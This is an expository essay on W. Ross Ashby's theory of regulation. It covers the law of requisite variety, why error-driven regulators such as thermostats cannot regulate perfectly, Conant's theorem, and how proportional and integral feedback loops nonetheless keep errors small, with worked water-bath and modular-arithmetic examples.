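# Why error-driven regulators must let some disturbance through before acting

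## Regulation in Ashby's terms: disturbance, outcome and error

Regulation means keeping a quantity within acceptable limits despite outside disturbances. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, an autopilot regulates an aircraft's attitude, and a mammal's body regulates its blood temperature. Regulation is central to cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Many regulators, including the ordinary thermostat, respond only to error, so they cannot act until the quantity has deviated. This limits how well they can work, which matters most where a single deviation does irreparable damage.

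The argument for that limit comes from W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. In *Design for a Brain* (1952, revised 1960), Ashby tried to explain how a nervous system that works like a machine can produce adaptive behaviour. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he developed a general theory of regulation that requires only elementary algebra.

### The parts of a regulated system

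One of Ashby's examples is a thermostat meant to keep a water bath between 36 and 37 °C. Someone is walking towards the bath, about to plunge in a cold flask.

The flask is a *disturbance* (D), anything that would push the outcome away from where it should be if nobody acted. Cold draughts, an added jug of cold water and a patch of sunlight moving towards the bath are disturbances too. The *environment* (T) is the system through which disturbance and regulator together produce the outcome. Here it consists of the vessel, the water, and the way heat moves between the water and whatever touches it. Ashby describes it as the part that a would-be regulator has to take for granted. The *regulator* (R), here the thermostat and the heater it switches, acts to keep disturbances from reaching the outcome. The *outcome* (E) is the temperature of the water, and the range from 36 to 37 °C is the *acceptable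 set*, which Ashby writes as η (eta).

The letter E stands for "essential variables", a term that reflects the scheme's origin in biology. After meeting a cat, a mouse may be crouching or running, warm or cool, with two ears or one, and people would still say that it had survived, but they would not if it were in four pieces. Survival therefore means that certain variables have stayed within physiological limits, and Ashby treats the mouse's limits and the bath's one-degree range as the same kind of thing. The scheme also allows a disturbance to have several components, as when a draught and a flask arrive together, and the acceptable set to carry several conditions. Ashby suggests, for instance, a thermostat that must usually hold 36 to 37 °C and must also return to that range within one minute after a displacement of ten degrees.

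### Variety, and how much of it a regulator needs

Suppose a buyer tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. One record fluctuates enough that the buyer could work out roughly when something hot or cold reached the water. The other is almost flat. Ashby would buy the second bath because its record gives him no information about the disturbances. On this view, a good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbance to the outcome.

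Ashby measures that flow using *variety*, the number of distinct elements in a set. A string of twelve letters that contains only a, b and c has a variety of three. Variety is often more convenient to express in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of this number. A pack of 52 cards then has a variety of 5.7 bits, and a set with only one distinct element has zero bits. The count depends partly on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. Similarly, whether 36.2 and 36.3 °C count as one outcome or two depends on the thermometer.

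Ashby then describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D picks a row. Player R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. As an illustration, suppose the bath water starts at 37 °C and there are six possible disturbances, which would cool it by zero to five degrees. The heater has three settings, and an attendant sees the disturbance coming and sets the heater to match.

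| Disturbance: cooling if nobody acts | Heater adds 0 °C | Heater adds 2 °C | Heater adds 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| 1 °C | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| 2 °C | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| 3 °C | 34 | 36 | 38 |
| 4 °C | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| 5 °C | 32 | 34 | 36 |

Every row contains either 36 or 37, so an attendant who chooses well can always keep the bath in the acceptable set. But no choice of settings will produce the same temperature in all six cases. With the heater at a fixed setting, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, so no temperature occurs twice in the same column. A given temperature can therefore appear at most three times in the table, once for each setting, and the six rows need at least two different temperatures.

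This is Ashby's *law of requisite variety* in its counting form. If no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

With two heater settings instead of three, the bath would reach at least three different temperatures across the possible disturbances. Only two whole-degree values are acceptable, so at least one disturbance would drive the bath out of range. With six settings, the minimum falls to one temperature. When variety is measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. For the table above, that is about 2.6 bits minus 1.6 bits, which leaves one bit, or two outcomes. Ashby summarizes the result as "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D".

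The proviso about single responses matters because the environment may itself give different disturbances the same effect. Thick insulation round the bath would make several different draughts affect the water in the same way, whatever the heater did. Ashby allows for this by lowering the floor by a further factor of *k* if one response can lead from up to *k* disturbances to the same outcome. A tortoise's shell protects in this way, since it reduces all kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing without any reaction from the tortoise. A fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with its own parry, so he needs both a repertoire of parries and information about the thrust.

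In simple cases the law is close to common sense, as Ashby admits. His example is a press photographer who must photograph twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. If all the negatives are to have the same density and sharpness, the camera must have at least twenty settings. With only ten, the negatives would come out in at least two grades. No new device or circuit could overturn the law, because it is a statement about how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table.

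The same arithmetic is less obvious in a large system. One of Ashby's exercises has a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each send sixty letters a minute for eight hours in a code worth two bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day against a disturbance of ten million, so complete regulation is impossible however clever he is. Even if his intelligence were complete, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours. A regulator needs enough capacity both to sense and to act. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica, this is perhaps the most famous principle of cybernetics, and some would say the only successful one.

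### Two orders of events

In the game on the table, events happen in a fixed order. A disturbance threatens, and the regulator receives information about it and selects a response. The disturbance and response then act together on the environment, and an outcome exists only after that. This order requires the regulator to work faster than the environment.

A regulator can sometimes respond to a disturbance before it affects the outcome. When a cat approaches, for example, a mouse may see or smell it and reach its hole before the cat strikes. Ashby says that in such a case the animal has reacted to the threat rather than to the disaster, and so has forestalled the disaster. The mouse's essential variables do not change, even though it has had to run.

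The water bath works in a different order. The cold flask goes in and draws heat from the water, the water temperature drops, and the drop makes the thermostat switch on the heater. The thermostat does not respond to the person carrying the flask across the room, to approaching sunlight or to an open door until the water temperature changes. Ashby finds this arrangement in the body as well. A long shortage of oxygen in the tissues eventually raises the number of red cells in the blood, which helps to restore the supply. People who move to high altitudes develop this increase, but the lack of oxygen triggers it, and their decision to move has no effect on the blood until they reach thin air.

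Information about a disturbance can reach a regulator by two routes. It can come directly from the disturbance, before the outcome changes, as when a mouse sees a cat. Or it can come through the outcome, in which case the disturbance acts on the environment, the environment changes the outcome, and that change sets off the regulator. Ashby also mentions an intermediate arrangement, in which the regulator detects a change elsewhere in the environment before the outcome changes. The route through the outcome is longer and can lose much of the information about the disturbance. For example, a thermostat registers a fall of half a degree, but a small flask, a draught or a splash of cold water might have caused it.

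This is separate from capacity. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen and a ship with a stuck rudder are both limited by too narrow a channel, and cleaning the windscreen or freeing the rudder would fix the problem. Even if the bath's heater had a hundred settings, the thermostat would still receive no information about the flask until the water had begun to cool.

Ashby already calls a regulator like the thermostat "error-controlled" in his 1956 book. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish *error-controlled* (or "error-driven") regulation, in which the regulator gets its information about the disturbance only from its effect on the outcome, from *cause-controlled* regulation, in which it senses the disturbance itself and can act before the outcome changes. Their example is a cow, which has both. A centre in the cow's brain increases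 heat production in the muscles and liver, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet if an experimenter puts a sensitive temperature recorder in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the recorded temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold air and the body has begun to make heat before the blood could cool. Conant and Ashby conclude that in ordinary life the error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve. They call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", a judgement that depends partly on what one takes perfect regulation to be.

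### The goal and the standard of perfection

Judging a regulator requires knowing its goal, which Ashby's theory does not supply. Goals differ: a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, while one machine must keep an incubating room hot and another a refrigerating room cold. Throughout the book, Ashby assumes that outside considerations have already fixed the set of acceptable outcomes, and he asks only how to keep the outcome within it. His methods can show whether a given regulator will hold the bath between 36 and 37 °C, but the people who use the bath must decide whether that range is right for whatever is in the flask.

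Regulation is perfect when the outcome is the same whatever the disturbance, which is a stricter standard than staying within the acceptable set. The attendant with three heater settings always keeps the bath in range, but the water ends at 36 °C after some disturbances and at 37 °C after others, so some variety still gets through. With six settings, adding anything from zero to five degrees, the attendant could bring the water to 37 °C every time, which would be perfect regulation. The outcome can be constant even when the regulated system moves. When a searchlight follows an aircraft accurately, its angle to the ground varies widely, but the outcome is the angle between the beam and the aircraft, which stays at zero.

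Ashby ties this standard to control. He imagines a controller who sets the target that the regulator must pursue. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcomes he chooses, in any order, regardless of the disturbances. Otherwise, the disturbances partly determine the result. A regulator that senses the disturbance itself can in principle meet this standard, given enough variety in its responses and enough time to use them. Ashby went on to prove that a regulator working from error alone cannot.

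## Ashby's proof that regulation by error cannot be perfect

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby returns to the game in which the disturbance, D, picks a row of the table of outcomes and the regulator, R, picks a column. He changes the game so that R no longer sees D's row, and the outcome must determine R's column through a fixed rule, which R's designer can choose freely. Ashby writes that R then "can achieve no regulation, no matter how R is constructed", and the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do. He says this is easy to show but omits the proof.

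The new rule looks circular, because R's choice helps to determine the outcome that determines R's choice. The same is true of a bath with a thermostat, where the heater setting and the temperature depend on each other and the bath can settle only at a temperature consistent with the setting. Likewise, an outcome in the new game must lead R to the choice that helps to produce it.

### The missing proof

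The proof needs three premises:

1. The disturbance and the response together fix the outcome.
2. Under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. In the table, no outcome occurs twice in the same column.
3. The outcome alone fixes the response, so that whenever the outcome is the same, the response is the same.

Suppose that two different disturbances end in the same outcome. Since the outcome alone determines the response, both disturbances get the same response. The outcome then appears twice in that response's column, which the table does not allow. Different disturbances therefore always end in different outcomes, so there are at least as many outcomes as disturbances.

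The table gives E = T(D, R), and the regulator follows some rule R = f(E). Anyone who knows the table and the rule can work out the disturbance from an outcome *e* by looking up the response f(*e*), going to that column, finding the only place where *e* appears, and reading off the row. The outcome therefore preserves all the information about the disturbance, whereas a good regulator, by Ashby's own test, would keep that information from reaching the outcome.

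The same result holds when disturbances come at random and some are likelier than others. Variety then gives way to *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which weights each possibility by its probability and equals the variety in bits when all possibilities are equally likely. Ashby uses entropy for a second proof of the law of requisite variety, and his notation needs only one extra step to cover regulation by error. The premise about columns becomes the condition that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

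H(E) = H(E, R) = H(R) + H(E given R) ≥ H(R) + H(D given R) = H(D, R) ≥ H(D).

The first equality is the extra step, and it holds because R depends only on E, so knowing both gives no more information than knowing E. The middle inequality is the condition about columns, and the other steps hold for any two uncertain quantities. The outcome is therefore at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

In the earlier example of the bath with six disturbances and three heater settings, an attendant who saw each disturbance coming could always keep the temperature in range. An attendant who can read only the temperature at which the water settles does much worse, whatever rule he uses to set the heater from that reading. If the water settles in all six cases, it settles at six different temperatures, and only two of them can be acceptable. He could do equally well by leaving the heater off, which gives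 37 °C when nothing happens and 36 °C after the mildest disturbance.

### An example with three states

The smallest useful example has three disturbances, three responses and three outcomes, each numbered 0, 1 and 2. The outcome is the disturbance plus the response, with counting returning to 0 after 2, so 1 + 2 gives 0 and 2 + 2 gives 1. Under this rule, minus 1 equals 2 and minus 2 equals 1. The aim is to hold the outcome at 0.

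| Regulator's rule | Outcome for disturbance 0 | Outcome for disturbance 1 | Outcome for disturbance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond with 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Respond with minus the disturbance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respond with minus the outcome | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Respond with the outcome | 0, 1 or 2 | none | none |

A regulator that senses the disturbance and responds with its negative is perfect. A regulator that senses only the outcome, and responds with the negative of that, turns disturbances 0, 1 and 2 into outcomes 0, 2 and 1. For disturbance 1, the only consistent outcome is 2, because the response is then 1 (the negative of 2, modulo 3) and 1 + 1 = 2. The regulator changes which disturbance leads to which error, but leaves as many errors as if it had done nothing.

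In the bottom row, the response equals the outcome, so the outcome has to equal the disturbance plus itself. This is possible only when the disturbance is 0, in which case any of the three outcomes works. No outcome works for disturbance 1, because outcome 0 requires response 0, which gives outcome 1; outcome 1 requires response 1, which gives outcome 2; and outcome 2 requires response 2, which gives outcome 0. Ashby's proof therefore assumes, without stating it, that every disturbance has at least one outcome consistent with the regulator's rule.

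In this small world, a regulator assigns one of three responses to each of three outcomes, so 27 regulators are possible. The premise excludes 21 of them because each leaves at least one disturbance without a consistent outcome. Of the remaining six, three give the same response whatever the outcome. The other three respond with minus the outcome, or with that plus a constant, and only reshuffle the errors.

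The temperature of a bath in that condition still changes over time. Suppose the attendant switches the heater off at 37 °C or above, adds two degrees at 36 °C and adds four at anything colder. If a disturbance cools the water by one degree to 36 °C, he adds two degrees. The water reaches 38 °C, so he switches the heater off, and the water falls back to 36 °C. Household thermostats normally cycle like this, but a table with one outcome per play cannot represent such a cycle. Later in the same chapter, Ashby remarks that in most physical regulators the outcome depends on the equilibrium the environment reaches. Where there is an equilibrium, the premise holds.

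### The blocked channel

For readers who do not want the formal proof, Ashby offers "a simpler line of reasoning". The regulator receives information about the disturbance only through the environment and the outcome. If it succeeds to any degree, the outcome varies less than the disturbance and so can carry less information. If it held the outcome completely constant, it would receive no information about which disturbance to counteract. The better it regulates, the more it blocks the channel it depends on. Ashby concludes that any success "can at best be partial".

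*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a blunter version from the cybernetics literature, a proof by contradiction. If the regulator succeeded completely, it would cut itself off from the only information that could make it successful, "which is absurd". Information theory has since provided a neater way to state the conflict. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) describes the regulator's job as minimizing the *mutual information* between the thing it protects and the environment, which is how much knowing one would reveal about the other, but an error-driven regulator depends on that same mutual information to act.

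Ashby's two arguments lead to different conclusions, although he presents the blocked-channel argument as an easier way to reach the same one. In the formal proof he concludes that there is no regulation, and in the informal blocked-channel argument that regulation is at best partial. The conclusions differ because only the formal proof relies on the premise that no outcome occurs twice in a column.

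The informal argument can be made exact without that premise. Suppose an error-driven regulator produces the same outcome for every disturbance. Its response depends only on the outcome, so it never changes, and a heater stuck at that setting would have done just as well. Error-driven regulation of this kind can therefore be perfect only where some fixed response would be perfect too, as when a shell or a thick layer of insulation provides all the protection. A theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, also quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, supports a similar conclusion. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit beyond what is attainable without information, and a constant outcome provides no information.

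Regulation can still partly succeed if different disturbances can produce the same outcome under the same response. Suppose that when the heater is off, the bath's insulation absorbs a small draught, and that when the heater is on, a cold flask brings the bath to the same temperature with or without a draught.

| Disturbance | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 °C | 40 °C |
| Small draught | 37 °C | 39 °C |
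| Cold flask | 35 °C | 36 °C |
| Cold flask and draught | 34 °C | 36 °C |

Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the water is below 37 °C. With no disturbance, or with only a draught, the bath settles at 37 °C with the heater off. With the flask, it settles at 36 °C with the heater on. The thermostat therefore lets through two temperatures, both acceptable. Either fixed heater setting would let through three and miss the acceptable range in two cases out of four. The thermostat thus partly regulates the bath by error alone, in a table that satisfies every other premise of the proof.

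The same counting gives a general floor. If no outcome occurs more than *k* times in a column, at most *k* disturbances can share an outcome, so

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ *k*.

In this example, the floor is four divided by two. The floor is lower for a regulator that senses the disturbance, because it is divided again by the number of responses. The error-driven regulator's floor doesn't depend on the number of responses, so a heater with a hundred settings has the same floor as a heater with two. Any regulation it achieves comes from disturbances that already lead to the same outcome under some response.

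### Conant's theorem and Ashby's notebooks

Ashby reached "no regulation" in stages. He kept a private journal for decades and closed his entries with one-line summaries, which are listed on ashby.info, an online archive of his papers. In early November 1953, he summarized the law of requisite variety as "Only variation can force variation down". Twelve pages later, Ashby (1953) gave a first limit on regulation by error in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, writing that such a regulator cannot reduce the incoming variation to less than a half.

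The figure of one half can be derived from two facts, though Ashby may not have derived it this way. First, if the outcome alone determines the response, the responses cannot have more variety than the outcomes. Second, by the law of requisite variety, the variety of the outcomes, in bits, is at least that of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Together, these imply that the outcomes have at least half the variety of the disturbances. The reasoning is sound, but the bound is weaker than it could be, because the argument limits only the number of responses and ignores that each one is tied to a particular outcome.

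Ashby saw that something was wrong and added "But see 4688" to the summary. The discussion that starts on that page ends less than a week later with the statement that error-controlled regulation "is possible only by blocking conduction". This may well mean, as the insulated bath illustrates, that the variety can be lost only on the way through the environment. The stronger claim appeared in the book three years later.

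Ashby then left the question for a long time. His keyword index, which ashby.info's *Error* reproduces, has entries for the word from only 1953 and 1968. The February 1968 entry records "Conant's theorem", that the error-controlled feedback regulator conserves information. Roger Conant was an engineer at the University of Illinois, where Ashby was then working, and the journal goes on to summarize his thesis. The theorem seems to have made Ashby question a dictum he had written in 1967, that the function of the brain is to find complicated ways of stopping information from flowing. A note beside the dictum reads "But see 6832!", and page 6832 contains his discussion of Conant.

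Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, showed that error-controlled regulators are essentially coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances, meaning regularities that make some sequences more likely than others. Cause-controlled regulators escape some of the limits of error-controlled ones, and the important factor for them is their channel capacity, the amount of information they can pass on in a given time.

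It sounds odd that a device could regulate and yet conserve all the information about what disturbed it. The three-hour clock shows how it can, if the game is now played over and over and the regulator may use the past. Let the regulator begin with the response 0. After each play it works out from the outcome, and from its own last response, what the disturbance was, and it sets its next response to cancel that. The outcome is then always the new disturbance minus the previous one. Suppose the disturbances run

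1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0.

The outcomes are

1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

Most of the errors are gone, but a running total of the outcomes, on the three-hour clock, reproduces the disturbances exactly. The regulator has recoded the sequence as mostly zeros without losing any information, much as a file-compression program might store only the changes from one frame of a film to the next.

How much this achieves depends on how predictable each disturbance is from the one before. If the disturbance stays the same nine times in ten, and otherwise jumps to one of the two other values at random, the outcome is wrong only one time in ten. The outcome's entropy is then about 0.57 bits per play, compared with 1.58 bits for a regulator that always responds with 0. This is also the amount of new information in each disturbance, given the one before. If instead each disturbance is independent of the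 last and all three values are equally likely, the outcome is wrong two times in three, just as if the regulator had done nothing.

In a journal entry from December 1970, Ashby linked the error-controlled regulator to "the doctor who is one patient behind in his treatments". Such a doctor gives each patient the right treatment for the previous patient's illness. In an epidemic, when patients have the same illness, he treats everyone correctly except the first. On an ordinary day, when patients' illnesses differ, he does no better than if he prescribed the same thing to everyone.

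Conant and Ashby restated the theorem in 1970 in terms of whether the flow of information from disturbance to outcome is "conserved or lossy". They write that regulation by error conserves it, so the entropy of the outcomes cannot fall to zero. This conclusion is rightly more cautious than the 1956 claim, because a regulator that conserves information about a long run of disturbances may still greatly reduce the uncertainty of each outcome, as the clock example does. But it cannot reduce that uncertainty below the rate at which the disturbances produce new information, so the uncertainty could reach zero only if the disturbances became wholly predictable.

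The same paper is famous for a different theorem, that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a model of the system it regulates, meaning that its responses are a mapping of the system's states. The theorem also covers error-controlled regulators, because "best possible" means only that the entropy of the outcomes is as low as the arrangement allows. A regulator can meet that standard and still let some variation through, as even the best possible thermostat does.

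Much of the later work on these questions concerns the regularities themselves. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, distinguish information as surprise from stored information that a system can act on, and they see this distinction behind Ashby's emphasis on requisite variety. In the clock example, the regulator can act on its stored record of the last disturbance only because disturbances tend to persist. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's commentary on the 1970 paper, rereads Conant and Ashby in the light of half a century of nonlinear dynamics and information theory. He takes the main lesson of that period to be that prediction and design are inherently difficult, with chaos as a leading example. This matters for Conant's result because the regulator needs a regularity it can use in time. A chaotic disturbance follows a strict rule, which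 gives the regulator a constraint to exploit, but small errors about the disturbance's present state grow until the forecast is useless.

### Where a critic can press

The easiest premise to challenge is that no two disturbances have the same outcome under one response. Ashby adopts it because tables with repeated outcomes make R's game "too easy to be of interest". This justifies studying the hard case but doesn't show that real environments are like it. Insulation can give different disturbances the same outcome, and so can measuring the outcome with a coarse thermometer. Without the premise, "no regulation" no longer follows, but a weaker result does: if the outcome never varied, the regulator's response would never vary either.

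The proof also treats disturbance, response and outcome as a single play of the game, as if cause and correction happened together. Control engineers have a different objection to Ashby's treatment of time. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) argues that he starts from a "perfect regulator" that nobody could build, because it would have to counter a disturbance in real time as it occurs, whereas any student of control theory would start from feedback. This is only partly fair, since a mouse that smells the cat early enough does act in time. And even if no regulator could meet the standard, it would still be true that error-driven ones can't. But the engineers are right that feedback needs to be studied over time. In a real loop, the error at one moment guides the correction at the next. Once the game allows this, a regulator can counter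 much of any disturbance that lasts, although it still has to let the start through.

The third premise, that the outcome alone fixes the response, also means that the regulator has no memory. Ashby dropped that restriction a few pages later. He describes a regulator that receives only one of two signals, "good" or "bad". It keeps changing its state while the signal is bad and stays in its current state when the signal turns good. When this regulator is coupled to an environment, the pair cannot settle outside the acceptable set, so they keep changing until they reach a resting state inside it. The proof does not apply to such a device, because its response depends on how it reached the outcome and may therefore differ at the same good outcome. Conant and Ashby maintain that their general scheme can accommodate memory if the sets are defined suitably, for instance by letting the variables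 depend on earlier times. That is true, but it changes what the proof establishes. If an "outcome" is a whole history, the proof shows that different disturbances must leave different histories. Those histories can differ in just a single brief error at the beginning, and the proof does not determine how long the error lasts.

The theorem differs from everyday experience with thermostats mainly because of its last premise, that outcomes are counted and not measured. If a hundred disturbances leave a bath at a hundred different temperatures, the count is the same whether these lie between 0 and 99 °C or between 36.99 and 37.00 °C. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* makes the related criticism that the law of requisite variety ignores the scale at which information applies. Conant and Ashby list three tests of success: whether the outcome stays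 within a set of good ones, whether its root-mean-square error is small, and whether its entropy is small. They choose entropy, partly because it works for outcomes that can only be classified, such as the species of fish in a trawl. They note that the tests tend to agree when outcomes can be measured, and coincide when the outcome is completely constant, though a mathematician can devise cases in which they disagree. A feedback loop with a strong response is an ordinary example of such disagreement, because it can keep the errors within a very narrow band while every one of them stays distinct.

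After the proof, Ashby explains that imperfect regulation can still be useful because the states of an essential variable often lie along a scale of undesirability, with no sharp line between normal and lethal. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and reversing the process halfway may save its life, though the animal will already have suffered some discomfort. The regulator can use information from small errors to prevent large ones. Ashby calls this the basic theory of the simple feedback regulator, and he devotes the rest of the book to such regulators.

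## How small a feedback loop can make the error

Engineers routinely build working regulators that act on error, which is an obvious objection to Ashby's claim that such regulators can achieve no regulation. Cziko and Marken (1992), in *Posts on Cybernetics and Systems Theory*, describe a $49 radio-control kit for model cars and boats with two small servomotors. With the power off, a person could swing an arm on the motor by hand through about 90 degrees. With the power on, the motor resisted, and pulling hard on a rubber band tied to the arm hardly moved it. A servomotor of this kind senses only the position of its own shaft, so it detects the band's pull only through the slight movement the pull causes.

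### The proportional loop

The simplest such regulator pushes back in proportion to the error. Suppose a disturbance would move the outcome *d* units from its target if nobody acted, and the regulator pushes back *G* units for each unit of error *e*. *G* is the *loop gain*. The error is the part of the disturbance that the regulator fails to cancel, so

e = d − G × e, which gives e = d ÷ (1 + G).

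With a gain of 99, a disturbance of 100 leaves an error of 1. That error makes the regulator push back with a force of 99. If the error fell to zero, the push would stop and the whole disturbance would come through. Raising the gain to 999 would cut the error to 0.1, but no finite gain brings it to zero.

This loop meets all three premises of Ashby's proof. If the disturbance can be any whole number from −100 to 100, each of the 201 possible disturbances leaves a different error, and these errors are spaced 0.01 apart from −1 to 1. Anyone who can read the error to two decimal places can multiply it by 100 to recover the disturbance exactly.

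So Ashby's count is right, but the errors are a hundred times smaller. If all 201 disturbances are equally likely, the disturbances and the errors both have an entropy of about 7.65 bits. By this measure, which Conant and Ashby preferred, the regulator has done nothing. But the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large deviations and is the measure most engineers would use, falls by 99 per cent, from 58 units to 0.58. For a temperature or a position, the distance from the target is usually what matters, and entropy does not measure it.

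The regulator also has to be strong enough. To cancel 99 per cent of every disturbance in this example, it needs responses of up to 99 units in either direction. If it could produce only 50, a disturbance of 100 would leave an error of 50, however high the gain. The law of requisite variety still applies. Cziko and Marken note that a hard enough pull could overpower the little motors.

High gain can also make a regulator faster. In *Open loop faster and simpler*, William T. Powers (1995) compares two amplifiers that each multiply a signal by about ten. One has no feedback and takes a second to reach 63 per cent of its final output. The other uses equally slow components with a raw gain of 100 and subtracts a tenth of its output from its input, giving a loop gain of 10. With an input of 1, its output starts climbing towards 100 but the feedback stops it near 10, so it reaches 63 per cent of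 its final output in less than a tenth of a second. The feedback also shrinks a one-unit disturbance added to the output to about 0.1.

Powers adds that if the raw gain fell from 100 to 20, the amplifier with feedback would still multiply by 9.5. That figure is too high. The loop gain would drop from 10 to 2, and by the usual formula the amplifier would multiply by only 6.7, compared with 9.1 before. Feedback protects the output very well when the loop gain is 99 but only modestly when it is 2, and delay and noise limit how high a designer can set the loop gain.

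### Errors inside the acceptable range

Ashby pointed out that a regulator can use small errors to guard against large ones. In the proportional loop, for example, errors of at most one unit are enough to deal with disturbances a hundred times as large. This works only if the small errors are tolerable, so it does not help where the first deviation does all the damage.

The water bath shows how much difference a tolerance makes. With only three heater settings, an attendant who saw only the settled temperature could not keep the bath in range against all six disturbances. If the heater can instead add any amount up to four degrees, and the thermostat makes it add four degrees for each degree the water is below 37 °C, the loop gain is 4.

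| Cooling if nobody acts | Temperature without heating | Heat added | Settled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 37 °C | 0 °C | 37.0 °C |
| 1 °C | 36 °C | 0.8 °C | 36.8 °C |
| 2 °C | 35 °C | 1.6 °C | 36.6 °C |
| 3 °C | 34 °C | 2.4 °C | 36.4 °C |
| 4 °C | 33 °C | 3.2 °C | 36.2 °C |
| 5 °C | 32 °C | 4.0 °C | 36.0 °C |

Six disturbances still produce six different temperatures, as the proof requires, but all six are acceptable. The heater is no more powerful than before, but temperatures and heater settings can now take values between whole degrees, so all six temperatures fit inside a range one degree wide. In general, the gain a designer needs is the largest disturbance divided by the largest acceptable error, minus one.

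Suppose the owner of the bath cares only whether the water is in range. There are then two outcomes, "in range" and "out of range", and the premise that different disturbances give different outcomes no longer holds. With the heater off, the two mildest disturbances leave the water in range and the other four leave it out of range. Ashby's conclusion of "no regulation" does not follow for these outcomes, and the thermostat keeps the water in range for all six disturbances.

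The thermostat can keep the bath in range in all six cases, though no fixed heater setting would, because it responds to tenths of a degree that the owner ignores. If it received only the message "in range", it would have to add the same heat every time, and it would fail. The example is therefore consistent with the weaker result that holds without the premise, that such a regulator can be perfect only where some fixed response would be too. An error-driven regulator can satisfy a tolerance completely, provided it can measure differences within that tolerance.

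Such a regulator can even more easily meet Ashby's compound target, which requires the bath to usually stay in range and to return there within a minute of a ten-degree displacement. The second condition applies only after a large error has occurred, so a regulator that detects disturbances through errors is at no disadvantage in meeting it. It mainly needs enough power. Warming ten litres of water from 26.5 to 36 °C in one minute takes about 6.6 kilowatts, ignoring losses, and a bath that might be displaced upwards would also need a cooler. With that equipment, the thermostat meets the whole target without being a perfect regulator in Ashby's sense, provided large displacements are rare enough to satisfy the word "usually".

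### Adding up past errors

A proportional regulator leaves a permanent error because its push depends on the present error. Engineers remove this error with *integral action*, in which the regulator responds to the sum of all past errors. People do something similar at an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap while the water is too cold, then leave it there when the water feels right.

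Suppose that at each step the regulator changes its correction by half the current error, in the opposite direction. A constant disturbance of 100 arrives when the correction is zero. The errors run

100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, …

and the corrections run

0, −50, −75, −87.5, −93.75, …

The error halves each time and tends to zero, while the correction settles at −100. The same rule works for a constant disturbance of any size.

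| Constant disturbance | Final error, proportional loop with gain 99 | Final error, integral loop | Final correction, integral loop | Sum of all errors, integral loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| 37 | 0.37 | 0 | −37 | 74 |
| −100 | −1 | 0 | 100 | −200 |

Once the loop settles, it regulates perfectly by Ashby's own standard, since the outcome is the same whichever constant disturbance is acting. The proof doesn't apply because the loop has memory, so at zero error its correction may be −100, −37 or 100, depending on earlier errors.

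The errors made along the way still contain the information about the disturbance. Half their sum equals the disturbance exactly, which is consistent with Conant's theorem. The regulator on the three-hour clock used the same method but corrected the full error at each step instead of half of it.

The stored correction can also cause error. If the disturbance of 100 suddenly stops, the correction of −100 remains and acts as a disturbance itself. The errors run −100, −50, −25 and so on until the stored correction is gone. Integral action removes the error that a lasting disturbance would leave, but each sudden change still causes a burst of error.

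Simple integral action cannot eliminate the error when a disturbance keeps growing. If the disturbance rises by one unit at every step, the same regulator falls behind until the error reaches 2. Adding half the error to the correction at each step then just matches the rise, so the error stays at 2 for as long as the disturbance keeps rising. To remove this error, the regulator must also sum the running total of the error, so that its correction can keep increasing even when the error is zero.

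### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a general rule for what the regulator must contain. Let P be an operation that reduces every disturbance of some kind to zero. For constant disturbances, P subtracts each value from the next. For disturbances that climb or fall at a steady rate, P does this twice. Now let the regulator choose its responses *r* so that P*r* = −Q*e*, where Q is its rule for reacting to errors. When the error is zero, the response then continues by itself in the same pattern as the disturbance: level, climbing, or whatever P prescribes. Since the error is the disturbance plus the response, applying P to both sides gives

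Pe = Pd + Pr = 0 − Qe, so (P + Q)e = 0.

The disturbance has dropped out, leaving an equation for the error alone. If the loop is stable, every solution decays to zero. With integral action, P subtracts each value from the next and Q halves the error, so the equation reduces to the earlier result that each error is half the one before.

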